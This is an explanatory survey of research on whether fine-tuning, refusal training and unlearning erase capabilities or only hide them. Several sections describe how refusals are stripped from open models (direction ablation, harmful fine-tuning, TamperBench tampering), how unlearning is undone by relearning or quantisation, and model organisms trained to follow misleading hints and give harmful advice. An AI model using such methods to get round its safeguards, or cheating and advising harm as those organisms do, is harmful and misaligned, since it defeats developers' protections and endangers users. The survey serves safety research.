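One test of whether the model could still process French compared its activations for coherent French sentences with those for the same sentences with their words shuffled. A model that has lost the language should represent the two versions similarly. The similarity rose sharply only after step 100. Until then, a relevant French passage also helped the model predict an English sentence as much as a relevant English passage did. By the end of fine-tuning, the French passage helped very little.

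The researchers then retrained several checkpoints on bilingual text. The checkpoint from step 100 regained the original model's French performance almost immediately. Those from step 1,000 onwards needed far more training, nearly as much as a model that had only seen English. That English-only model is an ignorant baseline, so the recovery-cost ratio for French had risen from near 0 to close to 1 during the same fine-tuning run, while the model's output showed little sign of the change.

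The pattern was similar when they kept French and dropped English, when they replaced French with Turkish, and when they trained without weight decay. But the representations began to fail within the first thousand steps, so the interval was much shorter than in the grammar. The length of this interval in one model therefore doesn't reliably predict its length in another.

The evidence from larger models is weaker. The researchers fine-tuned two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of open code-writing models, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion weights. They rewrote the Python training files so that all used the same indentation, or the same way of inserting values into text. The two timescales separated in only some cases. Indentation is also closer to a propensity than a capability, so even a clear result would be little evidence about knowledge of, for instance, biology.

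### Forgetting that is only apparent

Fine-tuning can lower a model's score faster than it could plausibly destroy the model's knowledge. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) named this effect spurious forgetting in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They trained a model on the biographies of 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from almost 100% to about 10%.

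They then briefly retrained the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for checkpoints from the first 150 steps of fine-tuning and to 96% for those from the end. The retraining questions did not contain the answers to the test questions, so the model must have kept those facts. This is stronger evidence that the knowledge survived than fast relearning alone, which might partly reflect how easy the material is to learn.

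Zheng and colleagues explain the drop as a loss of "task alignment", the ability to apply existing knowledge to a particular task. Their analysis of the weights suggested that the first 150 steps mostly undid what the model had learned about answering the old questions, and that the bottom layers were especially important. Freezing those layers raised accuracy on old tasks from 11% to 44%. The other methods they tried reached at most 22%.

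Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found that hidden facts can return even without retraining on old material. They taught a transformer about two groups of invented people. Group A's answers came from one half of the possible answers, and group B's from the other half. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers all came from B's half. Recall of group A collapsed, partly recovered as training continued on the same new people, and then slowly declined.

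In a simplified model of the network, all the facts share part of their representation because the questions have the same form. If α is the size of this shared part, training on new facts moves every old representation at about the same velocity:

velocity ≈ −α × (average error on the new facts)

The old facts therefore keep their positions relative to one another as they shift together towards the answers that are common among the new facts. The model then gives those answers instead of the correct ones for group A.

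Recovery depends on normalisation, a standard operation that rescales each representation to a fixed size. Because the size is fixed, a large shift common to all representations shrinks the part that distinguishes one fact from another. At first this helps with the new people, because their distinguishing parts still favour wrong answers. Once the network has learned the new people individually, the shift hinders correct answers, and training reverses it. Meanwhile, smaller changes specific to each fact accumulate and cause the lasting decline.

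When the researchers subtracted the common shift from the transformer's outputs, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. They also tested OLMo 2 1B, an open language model with about a billion weights. Its recall of real facts collapsed and then recovered when they fine-tuned it on invented people, but never recovered when they fine-tuned it on real products and their manufacturers. In both cases, removing the largest component of the change in each weight matrix brought back most of the facts lost in the collapse, while removing a random component of the same size did nothing.

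Palit et al. and Luo et al. agree that models first lose access to content quickly, then lose the content itself more slowly. In Luo et al.'s grammar, however, the deleted rules never returned by themselves, probably because every fine-tuning sequence was evidence against using them, whereas facts about new people are not evidence against facts about old ones.

A higher learning rate speeds up erasure in the grammar, but in Palit's transformer it also deepened the temporary collapse. A large drop in performance after fine-tuning at a high rate may therefore still be partly reversible.

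### Wrong tasks, thin wrappers and elastic models

Kotha and colleagues argued in 2024 that fine-tuning skews a model's implicit judgement of which task a prompt calls for, rather than erasing its capabilities, according to a summary in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025). For example, a model fine-tuned to summarise articles might respond to a translation request with a summary. If that is the only problem, a different prompt should restore the skill, and Kotha and colleagues found cases where it did. But the grammar network did not return to the deleted rules even when the prompt was full of them, so misjudging the task cannot explain every case.

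Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, suggested that fine-tuning often adds a thin "wrapper" around an existing capability. They trained small transformers to count a letter in a string, usually a, and then fine-tuned them to count b. In the fine-tuning strings, b always appeared one more time than a, so a network could succeed by counting a and adding one. Removing just 5 to 15 neurons from some of the fine-tuned networks restored their ability to count a and damaged their ability to count b. Probes could still read the number of a's from the activations.

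Jain and colleagues then used small language models that wrote children's stories. They fine-tuned models to stop writing plot twists, then retrained them to write twists again. They compared these with a control model that had seen no stories with twists in pretraining. One fine-tuned model and the control both started with twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 steps of retraining, the fine-tuned model included twists in 56% of its stories and the control in 31%, although the control had caught up by step 3,000. Fine-tuning had not fully suppressed twists in the other models, which started with them in 31% to 69% of their stories, so their fast recovery is less informative.

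The wrapper account fits the early part of the process that Luo and colleagues describe, when outputs have changed but representations have not. It does not explain why the underlying capability eventually decays. Jain and colleagues saw a hint of this decay in some of their experiments, where higher learning rates removed more information.

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared a model to a set of springs. They call its tendency to return to its pretrained behaviour elasticity. Their argument treats a language model as a program that compresses text, since better prediction allows shorter encoding. When a small amount of new data disturbs a model that has compressed two datasets together, the compression of each gets worse in inverse proportion to its size:

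size of dataset × change in compression ≈ the same for both datasets

If the pretraining data were 1,000 times larger than the fine-tuning data, the disturbance would harm what the model learned in fine-tuning about 1,000 times as much as what it learned in pretraining.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned models to write positive film reviews and then trained them on negative ones. The models trained more on positive reviews started out more positive, but their positivity fell faster and they ended up more negative. Training on safe and unsafe conversations gave a similar result. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

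They also saved models at successive stages of fine-tuning and found that training a later model on an earlier one's outputs gave a lower loss than the reverse. The difference was sometimes tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two directions also used different texts, so the earlier model's outputs may simply have been easier to learn.

The theory assumes that the model fits all its datasets jointly, but developers fine-tune after pretraining. In the review experiment, the new data also opposed the earlier fine-tuning, so the result does not show a model returning to its old behaviour unprompted. Elasticity may describe how a model's outputs respond to new training, but Luo's experiments showed no sign of it in the weights, which drifted steadily away from their pretrained values unless the researchers added an explicit pull towards them.

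### Reinforcement learning and other untested cases

Luo and colleagues mainly studied fine-tuning on a narrower version of the original data. When they instead replaced one level of the grammar with new rules, the network first lost much of its predictive ability, then slowly relearned the changed level and those above it. They did not establish whether the old representations survived.

All of Luo's experiments used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given text. The most important gap is reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers now commonly use both methods.

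Reinforcement learning often damages old skills less than supervised training does. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a model with three billion weights on mathematics, science questions and tool use. Performance on unrelated benchmarks hardly changed after reinforcement learning but fell substantially after supervised training that achieved similar gains on the new tasks. The size of the drop depended on how far the model's output probabilities on the new task had moved from the original ones. In a small image classifier, supervised training on labels chosen to minimise this movement preserved old skills even better than reinforcement learning. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, also attribute reinforcement learning's advantage over ordinary supervised training to its use of the model's own outputs.

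Harmon and colleagues found less of a difference. Across almost 30 combinations of models and training methods, they counted the questions that a model answered correctly before training and incorrectly afterwards, correcting for guessing. After training for step-by-step reasoning, forgetting was similar for the two methods. They caution that a model may answer a question wrongly after training because the test failed to elicit the knowledge, not because the model lost it. *CapTrack* (2026) separates these two possibilities more directly in models adapted to law and medicine. Underlying competence fell moderately on average, while robustness and default behaviour, such as refusing or giving complete answers, changed more.

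Evidence from inside the network is scarce. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, identified the attention heads that one model used to answer chemistry questions. After supervised training on science questions, the model still used about 52% of them. After further reinforcement learning, it used about 68%, even though its outputs had moved further from the original model's. This does not fit the relationship that Shenfeld and colleagues found. But these heads were for the subject of the new training, so the result is only weak evidence of what happens to suppressed capabilities.

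The interval could be longer or shorter under reinforcement learning. Once a model rarely produces a behaviour, its own outputs contain few examples of it, so training puts little direct pressure on that behaviour in either direction, which could lengthen the interval. But the updates are still noisy, and noise eroded the representations in Luo's grammar, so the interval could also be shorter. A direct test would suppress the same capability with both methods, then retrain checkpoints from each run alongside a baseline model that never learned it.

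## Refusal training and what it leaves in the model

Refusal training rewards a polite refusal whether or not the model could have answered, and it is not designed to delete knowledge. It therefore changes the model's tendency to answer but can leave the underlying knowledge intact, as with the deleted grammar rules in Luo and colleagues' experiments.

If a model knows the answers to 80% of the questions on a test but refuses to answer half of them at random, an evaluator who marks refusals as wrong will score it at 40%.

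How often a model refuses depends on the format of the test. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) tested two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of about 3,700 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They asked the questions both with and without the answer options. Llama refused many of the open-ended versions and Qwen refused fewer, but both almost always chose a letter when given options. Their multiple-choice accuracy was about the same on questions they had refused in open-ended form as on questions they had never refused.

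In Llama, the choice of a letter in a multiple-choice question formed within a few middle layers, whereas the refusal of an open-ended question built up gradually over many layers. Disabling the attention heads that contributed most to the choice of letter raised the probability of a typical first word of a refusal from under 1% to about 5%, while disabling random heads had almost no effect. Choosing a letter therefore seems to interfere with refusal, although the evidence from Qwen was weaker. A multiple-choice score is a reasonable measure of what a model knows, but a poor guide to whether it would refuse an ordinary request for help.

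### Refusal in the first few words

Refusals are easy to undo partly because training can produce them by changing only the beginning of an answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) showed this in Llama 2 and Gemma models, which are now several generations old. On a set of 330 harmful instructions, the chat version of Llama 2 7B began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

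The researchers then tested the pretrained version of the same model, which had no refusal training, and began its answers with a short refusal phrase. The share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. The model had already learned in pretraining that text that opens with a refusal seldom goes on to provide the help. Refusal training can therefore make a model look safe by teaching it to open with a few words of refusal.

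To test whether training takes this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared the pretrained and chat models' predictions at each position in a harmful answer. The predictions differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that. When the researchers supplied the opening of a harmful answer, the chat models' rate of harmful responses rose from near zero to more than 50% as the opening got longer.

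The usual training methods do little to change a model's behaviour beyond the opening of a response. Supervised fine-tuning examples do not normally include responses that start with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening that training could penalise.

Further fine-tuning on harmful examples also has its largest effect on the first few tokens. In one run, the share of harmful answers from Llama 2 7B Chat rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Qi and colleagues did not test a model that lacked the relevant knowledge, so these figures don't show how much easier it is to recover that knowledge than to learn it for the first time. But six steps could hardly have taught the model the many subjects the test covers.

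*ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes refusal in current models as concentrated in the first few tokens, though it relies on Qi and colleagues for that claim. The model's internal recognition of harm continues further into an answer than its refusals do. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that signs of harmfulness in the activations become clearer as a harmful answer continues. Inserting the marker that normally opens the model's turn makes these signs easiest to detect and can also trigger a refusal mid-answer.

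### A direction for refusal

Another explanation concerns the activations, which at any point in a network define a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared the average position for harmful instructions with the average for harmless ones. The difference between the two averages is a direction in that space.

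Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models, the largest with 72 billion weights, and found in each a single direction in the activations that largely controlled refusal. Removing the activations' component along this direction stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests. Adding the direction to the activations made them refuse harmless requests. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The researchers found these directions between the end of the instruction and the first word of the answer, which fits Qi and colleagues' finding that the opening of the answer matters most.

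Cancelling a direction gives a model no new information about explosives or viruses, so any correct answer has to come from knowledge already in the weights. This makes it better evidence of surviving knowledge than fine-tuning on harmful answers, which might teach the model something new. General abilities changed very little. The altered Llama 3 70B scored 79.8% on a broad knowledge test and 90.8% on school mathematics, compared with 79.9% and 91.2% for the original. Scores fell more consistently on a test of truthfulness, perhaps because its questions about conspiracy theories and stereotypes are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss.

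The altered Llama 2 7B complied with 80% of the harmful requests on one benchmark, but with 23% when the prompt included its developer's standing safety instructions. Arditi and colleagues warned that they did not know what the direction meant, and that it might represent harm or danger instead of refusal itself.

*Minionese* (2026) summarises two studies from 2025 that complicate earlier findings. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that could control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal, and found that a model could still represent a request as harmful when an adversarial prompt had stopped it from refusing.

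Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 sets of prompts that models should decline or often decline, including harmful requests, incomplete questions and tasks beyond a model's abilities. The sets gave clearly different directions, but strengthening any of them increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests in much the same way. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal. Cancelling the safety direction almost eliminated safety refusals, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the incomplete or impossible requests. A single direction is therefore too simple a description of refusal in general, but it is still a good approximation for the refusals that matter in a test of dangerous knowledge.

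### Dangerous capability with and without refusals

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured how much refusals conceal. They define the safety gap as the difference in "effective dangerous capabilities" between a released model and the same model after someone has removed its safeguards. No public test pairs realistic questions about weapons with expert answers, so they estimate this quantity from two separate measurements:

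effective dangerous capability ≈ accuracy on WMDP × rate of compliance with harmful requests

Accuracy is based on whichever of the four answer letters the model assigns the highest probability, even if its most likely response is a refusal. Compliance is measured on a separate set of more than 1,000 open-ended questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks.

In the Llama 3 family, accuracy on biology rose from around 55% at one billion weights to about 85% at 405 billion. Removing the refusals hardly changed these scores, but it raised compliance with dangerous requests from typically under 5% to up to 95%.

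Suppose compliance rises from 5% to 95% in both the smallest and the largest model. The smallest model's value goes from 0.55 × 0.05, or about 0.03, to 0.52, and the largest model's goes from 0.04 to 0.81. The two models look almost equally safe with refusals in place, but the gap is about 0.50 for the smallest and 0.77 for the largest. The measured results followed this pattern in both Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* reports values below 0.05 for most of the original models, regardless of size, because refusal improved along with knowledge. Llama-3.3-70B was an exception because it complied much more often even before any alteration.

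Multiplying the two figures assumes that a model is as accurate when it answers a dangerous request as when it answers the milder WMDP questions. If it is less accurate, the product overestimates the risk. Removing refusals by fine-tuning usually lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models, while cancelling the refusal direction had almost no effect. The multiple-choice scores did not reflect this loss, so they can make a fine-tuned model look more useful to an attacker than it is.

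### Tampering with 21 open models

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, tested whether refusals survive tampering in a wider range of open-weight models. They tampered with 21 models in nine ways, including fine-tuning on harmful data, fine-tuning on harmless data and changing the activations while a model runs. An automatic grader scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether they complied and how specific and convincing they were.

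For each model and each kind of tampering, the researchers searched for the version with the highest harmfulness score that kept at least 90% of the model's original score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Every model's highest harmfulness score across all kinds of tampering exceeded 0.74. For models with seven or eight billion parameters and no special defences, it was between 0.86 and 0.90.

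The limit on lost ability rules out models that agree to every request but have lost so much ability that they may be of little practical help to an attacker. When the search for the most harmful answers ran without this limit, one kind of fine-tuning reduced Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%.

Harmless fine-tuning also weakened refusals, though much less than deliberate attacks did. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious tampering. Larger models were not obviously more resistant. In a smaller set of tests, one form of harmful fine-tuning brought Qwen3-32B to 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, both higher than the eight-billion-parameter versions. Five of the 21 models had defences against tampering, but they also exceeded 0.74.

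Some of the 21 models were base models, which had not had instruction or safety training. After tampering, the instruction-trained Llama 3 models refused about as often as the base versions, and their harmful answers were usually slightly better. The Qwen3 models with further training remained somewhat less harmful than their base versions, so the Llama result does not hold for every model family.

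These scores measure how willingly and convincingly a model answers, and a convincing answer can be wrong. Hossain and colleagues give strong evidence that people can remove refusals without much loss of general ability. The multiple-choice results from Dombrowski and colleagues are more direct evidence that hazardous knowledge was in the model all along.

### Altered models in circulation

People now share models without refusals on a large scale. The NPR report *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WXXI News, May 2026) counted more than 6,000 models on the hosting site Hugging Face with labels indicating that someone had edited the weights to stop refusals, up from about 600 in 2024. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) counted more than 6,500 for July, but it included models with other labels for missing safeguards, so the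 two figures do not measure growth between May and July.

The alteration no longer requires much skill. Financial Times journalists removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, also from May 2026. The maker of the software they used said people had created over 3,500 altered models with it and downloaded them 13 million times.

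Nobody knows how much of this use is harmful, because the models run on people's own computers. Noam Schwartz, the head of the AI security company Alice, told NPR that such models can help catch criminals and support cybersecurity research. The same report describes a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research explosives.

Google told the Financial Times that this kind of alteration is a known problem for all open models and that it conducts rigorous safety evaluations before release. A person close to Meta said the company assesses its open models' capabilities and withholds any model it considers a catastrophic risk unless it finds sufficient safeguards. Such a policy protects the public only if the assessment measures what the model could do without its refusals.

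Developers of closed models have a stronger reply because their users cannot edit the weights. A refusal that a few gradient steps would undo can therefore still block most harmful requests. The original Llama models' compliance rate of under 5% shows that refusals work well when nobody tampers with the models. A company that runs its own model can also filter requests and cut off users. But WXXI News notes that people have got past closed models' refusals by phrasing harmful requests as poems. Sirisha Rambhatla, who worked on TamperBench, said in University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* (2026) that the weaknesses may not be unique to open models. She also defended open models as essential to research and accountability.

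### Other behaviours that training suppresses

Developers use similar training to stop other unwanted behaviour, such as cheating on a task. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how well this lasts in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, using model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to misbehave. One learned to cheat on multiple-choice questions. When the prompt hinted at a wrong answer, for example by claiming that an expert had chosen it, the model usually gave that answer. The other learned to write insecure code and then began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as suggesting expired medicines to a user who felt bored.

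The researchers tried to suppress both behaviours with supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded good answers, and gradient ascent on bad ones. They also introduced PEARL, a method that builds on Qi and colleagues' account of shallow refusals. PEARL collects the misbehaving model's bad answers, cuts them off at random points and makes the model continue from there. Reinforcement learning then rewards continuations that return to good behaviour, which trains the model to recover from a bad start as well as to avoid one.

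Next, He and colleagues trained the suppressed models further, either on the data that had originally caused the problem or on 6,000 harmless examples of step-by-step reasoning. The table shows results for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The cheating rate is the share of questions that the model answered correctly without a hint but answered wrongly when a hint suggested that wrong answer. Before suppression, the cheating rate was 70.3%, and the insecure-code model gave harmful answers 29.5% of the time.

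| Method | Cheating after suppression | After 2,000 cheating examples | After harmless reasoning data | Harmful answers after suppression | After 18,000 insecure-code examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 35.5% | 11.1% | 3.8% | 14.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 6.6% | 36.3% | 12.4% | 3.2% | 6.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 21.8% | 4.1% | 1.0% | 1.7% |

In the harmful-answer results, both reinforcement learning and PEARL began with a short round of supervised fine-tuning. Gradient ascent did worse on cheating, leaving a rate of 44.7%. On a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, gradient ascent cut cheating to 0.6% but left the model with less than 1% accuracy on questions that contained a hint.

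Practising on half-finished bad answers was not enough by itself. When GPT-OSS-20B practised this way through supervised training, it still cheated 35.4% of the time after training on 2,000 more cheating examples, about as often as with ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

PEARL was not always the most durable method. On Qwen3-4B, the cheating rate was about 7.5% with both PEARL and supervised fine-tuning after training on 500 examples of the original bad data, but supervised fine-tuning kept it lower after 2,000. He et al. attribute this to the supervised fine-tuning examples, which directly targeted the hints that triggered the cheating. Training on harmless reasoning data also raised Qwen's cheating rate less after supervised fine-tuning (from 3.9% to 4.5%) than after PEARL (from 1.6% to 4.0%), although the final rate was still slightly lower with PEARL.

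The harmful answers from the insecure-code model did not return after harmless reasoning training. After supervised fine-tuning, they fell from 3.6% to 0.9% in that test. Whether ordinary further training revives a behaviour therefore depends on both the behaviour and the method that suppressed it.

After fine-tuning on 18,000 insecure-code examples, the original GPT-OSS-20B, which had never learned to misbehave in this way, gave harmful answers 26.5% of the time. The model that had learned the behaviour and then had it suppressed by supervised fine-tuning gave them 14.8% of the time after training on the same data. Its rebound is therefore weak evidence of a hidden tendency, because the insecure code could create the behaviour in a model that had never learned it, and at a higher rate.

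Cheating returned after training on harmless reasoning data, which is better evidence that a tendency had survived because those data contained no examples of cheating. But the original model already followed misleading hints 26.1% of the time, so the increase may partly be a return to habits it had before it was trained to cheat.

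## Unlearning methods and what survives them

Refusal training targets a model's willingness to answer, while unlearning targets the knowledge itself. Most unlearning methods minimise a sum of two losses:

total loss = L_forget (forget set) + λ × L_retain (retain set)

The first term falls as the model gets worse on the forget set. The second term rises if the model gets worse on the retain set, a sample of text it should still handle well. The weight λ sets the balance between them. The main methods differ mostly in the first term.

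### Three ways to make a model forget

Gradient ascent is the simplest. Ordinary training minimises −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct text. Gradient ascent reverses the sign:

L_forget = log p(forget text)

This loss has no lower limit, so training can keep pushing p down long after the model has stopped producing the text. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) points out that the gradients can become arbitrarily large and destroy the model's general abilities. Developers therefore usually add a retention term, which is either the ordinary training loss on the retain set or a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on that set.

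Negative preference optimisation (NPO) weakens the push as forgetting proceeds. It compares the model with a frozen copy of the original, which gives the forget text probability p₀:

r = p(forget text) ÷ p₀(forget text)

L_forget = (2/β) × log(1 + r^β)

At the start r is 1. As r falls towards zero, the loss falls towards its minimum, which is also zero. The gradient is the same as in gradient ascent, but multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β). If β is 0.1, this multiplier starts at 1 and drops to about 0.18 when the forget text has become ten billion times less likely. A passage of 100 tokens becomes that much less likely if each token's probability falls by only about a fifth, because the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The multiplier never quite reaches zero, so NPO can also damage a model if it runs for long enough.

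Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on activations in a middle layer instead of on outputs. Let h be the model's activations at that layer, h₀ the original model's, u a random direction and c a fixed size:

L_forget = ‖h(forget text) − c·u‖²

L_retain = ‖h(retain text) − h₀(retain text)‖²

Training pushes the activations for every hazardous passage towards the same meaningless point, so the later layers no longer receive a usable representation of the text. Activations for other text should stay unchanged.

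Gradient ascent and NPO train only on the model's outputs, which small changes anywhere in the network may be enough to alter, while RMU trains on its internal activations. Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) found in *The Geometry of Ignorance* that activation measurements could distinguish gradient ascent from RMU even when the two produced equally poor answers. But none of the three losses specifically targets the weights that store the facts. A network can satisfy the RMU loss by diverting activations on their way to the later layers, which can leave intact any knowledge of the subject stored in those layers.

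### Hazardous knowledge and invented authors

WMDP, the multiple-choice test that Epifantsev and colleagues used to study refusals, is also a standard test of unlearning. Researchers mostly use its 1,273 biology and 1,987 cybersecurity questions. A successful method should lower accuracy to the 25% expected from guessing, with little effect on tests of general knowledge. Models learn this material from many sources during pretraining, so evaluators rarely have a model that never learned it to use as a baseline.

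TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors, makes a baseline easy to build. Researchers fine-tune one model on all the authors and a second, the baseline, on all but the 1%, 5% or 10% that the first must later forget. When Peleg and colleagues asked ten ordinary language models about these authors, none answered a single question correctly.

The right target on TOFU is the score of a model that never saw the data to be forgotten, which is above zero. In *BLADE*'s experiments, a small Llama model that had never seen the 1% of authors to be forgotten still gave the correct answers an average probability of 0.166. An unlearned model that scores far below such a baseline, as Kaleem's suppressed models did, is suppressing answers that a model without the knowledge would sometimes guess.

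Forgetting 20 invented authors may also be easier than forgetting hazardous biology. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) describes TOFU as closer to "untraining", which undoes the effect of particular training examples and may need only a slight change to the weights. WMDP requires removing a broad capability, so success on TOFU is poor evidence that a method would succeed on WMDP.

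### What returns after brief fine-tuning

Ataee and Triantafillou applied 12 unlearning methods to four language models, then briefly fine-tuned most of the unlearned models on 50 documents from the forget set. The table shows accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B after unlearning and after relearning. Adaptive RMU is a later variant of RMU.

| Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | General knowledge |
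|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 69.8% | 44.2% | 65.7% |
| RMU | 32.9% → 69.4% | 25.9% → 44.1% | 64.7% → 64.6% |
| Adaptive RMU | 26.9% → 68.7% | 25.6% → 44.2% | 61.4% → 64.6% |
| NPO | 52.9% → 69.4% | 27.6% → 42.9% | 62.9% → 64.7% |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7% → 24.7% | 26.6% → 26.6% | 26.8% → 28.7% |

RMU looked successful before relearning because it cut the model's biology score by more than half and left its general knowledge almost intact. Relearning on fifty documents then restored 99% of the lost biology accuracy. Accuracy on a small set of ordinary, harmless biology questions also recovered. RMU had cut it from 77.5% to 60%, and relearning brought it back to 77.5%.

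Gradient ascent has the lowest biology score in the table and the best resistance to relearning, but only because it broke the model's general abilities. General knowledge fell almost to the level of guessing, and perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose about a thousandfold on ordinary encyclopedia articles. Three other methods damaged the model similarly. The comparison with NPO is not entirely fair to gradient ascent, because the retention term had a weight of 1 for gradient ascent and 50 for NPO.

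TRIAGE, the framework the paper is named after, offers a way to spot such damage without relearning. It measures how strongly the model's loss responds to each weight, and how much this pattern changes after unlearning, on the forget set, on harmless text about neighbouring subjects and on general text. With RMU, the pattern changed by 7.1% on the forget set, 6.0% on neighbouring text and 0.2% on general text. With gradient ascent, the figures were 4.2%, 6.9% and 15.3%, although the last varied widely between samples. On Llama-3.1-8B, the models that recovered well had a large change on the forget set and a small one on general text. Ataee and Triantafillou warn that a large change does not prove removal, and RMU's quick recovery supports this warning.

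These results depend heavily on the model. On Qwen3-32B, 10 of the 12 methods left the biology score within two percentage points of the original 81.5%, so relearning raised it very little because there was little to recover. On Zephyr-7B, gradient ascent reduced both hazardous and general knowledge to about chance, yet relearning restored an average of 16.5 points on the WMDP questions. Even a collapsed model can therefore still contain some of the knowledge it seems to have lost. The experiments didn't include a baseline model that had never learned the material, so they can't separate recall from new learning or compare how much training each takes.

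### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

Xu and colleagues classify the results of unlearning by whether the forgetting is reversible and whether it is catastrophic. Forgetting is reversible if brief relearning restores nearly all the original performance on the forget set. It is catastrophic if performance on the retain set also collapses. Developers want forgetting that is irreversible but not catastrophic.

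A single unlearning request usually produced reversible, non-catastrophic forgetting. Gradient ascent with a retention penalty lowered Yi-6B's accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the learning rate, and relearning brought it back to about 77%. Unlearning also lowered accuracy on the retain set by about as many percentage points, so the method was not very selective.

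Gradient ascent without a retention term caused catastrophic forgetting over 100 consecutive unlearning requests, as random labels had. Relearning raised accuracy on the forget set from 9.1% to 80.0% when the unlearning had used a low learning rate, but only from zero to about 2% when the rate was six times higher.

The activations were a better sign than the scores of whether a model would recover. Xu and colleagues took the two directions along which the original model's activations varied most, then measured how far the average activation in each layer had moved in that plane. Before relearning, the average distance was about 12 in the model that later recovered and 133 in the one that did not. Relearning reduced the first to 1.4 but the second only to 105.

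The researchers found one candidate for irreversible, non-catastrophic forgetting. They combined gradient ascent and a retention term with a technique that changes only the weights most relevant to the forget set. Accuracy on the forget set fell to 27.8%, and retraining on unrelated text raised it only to 31.5%. But accuracy on the retain set also fell, from 65.5% to 51.4%. The retraining also included nothing from the forget set, although a tenth of that set had been enough to restore performance in their main experiments. The result therefore supports only the paper's description of the forgetting as "seemingly irreversible".

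Part of the explanation for reversibility is that a small change to the weights can have a large effect on the output. If unlearning changes the weights θ by a small amount δ, the new probability of the correct answer is approximately

log p(θ + δ) ≈ log p(θ) + ∇log p(θ) · δ

where ∇log p(θ) describes how sensitive the answer is to each weight. Gradient ascent chooses δ to lower the answer's probability as steeply as possible, so a short step is enough to make the model fail. For the same reason, a short step back is enough to make it succeed. In between, most of the computation that led to the answer has barely changed.

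Larger changes are harder to reverse because they interact across layers. Take a simplified network that multiplies its input by two weight matrices, W₁ and W₂, and let unlearning change them by E₁ and E₂:

(W₂ + E₂)(W₁ + E₁) = W₂W₁ + W₂E₁ + E₂W₁ + E₂E₁

If each change is 1% of the size of its matrix, the final term is about 0.01% of the original product. If each is 50%, the term is about 25%. A network with dozens of layers has many such products, and Xu and colleagues attribute irreversible damage to their accumulation. Real networks are not linear, so this is an intuition about the cause and can't be used to predict the threshold.

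### Recovery without retraining

Sometimes merely compressing a model brings back material it had unlearned. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) showed this for quantisation, which stores each weight at lower precision, typically with 4 or 8 bits instead of 16, to save memory. The experiments used methods and models that are now old, but a later replication on a newer model gave similar results.

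One experiment used the Harry Potter novels as the forget set and fan-written reference pages about them as the retain set. The researchers gave each model the start of a passage from the novels and scored its continuation from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched the original.

| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | not tested | 13.6 |
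| Gradient ascent with a retention penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO with a retention penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
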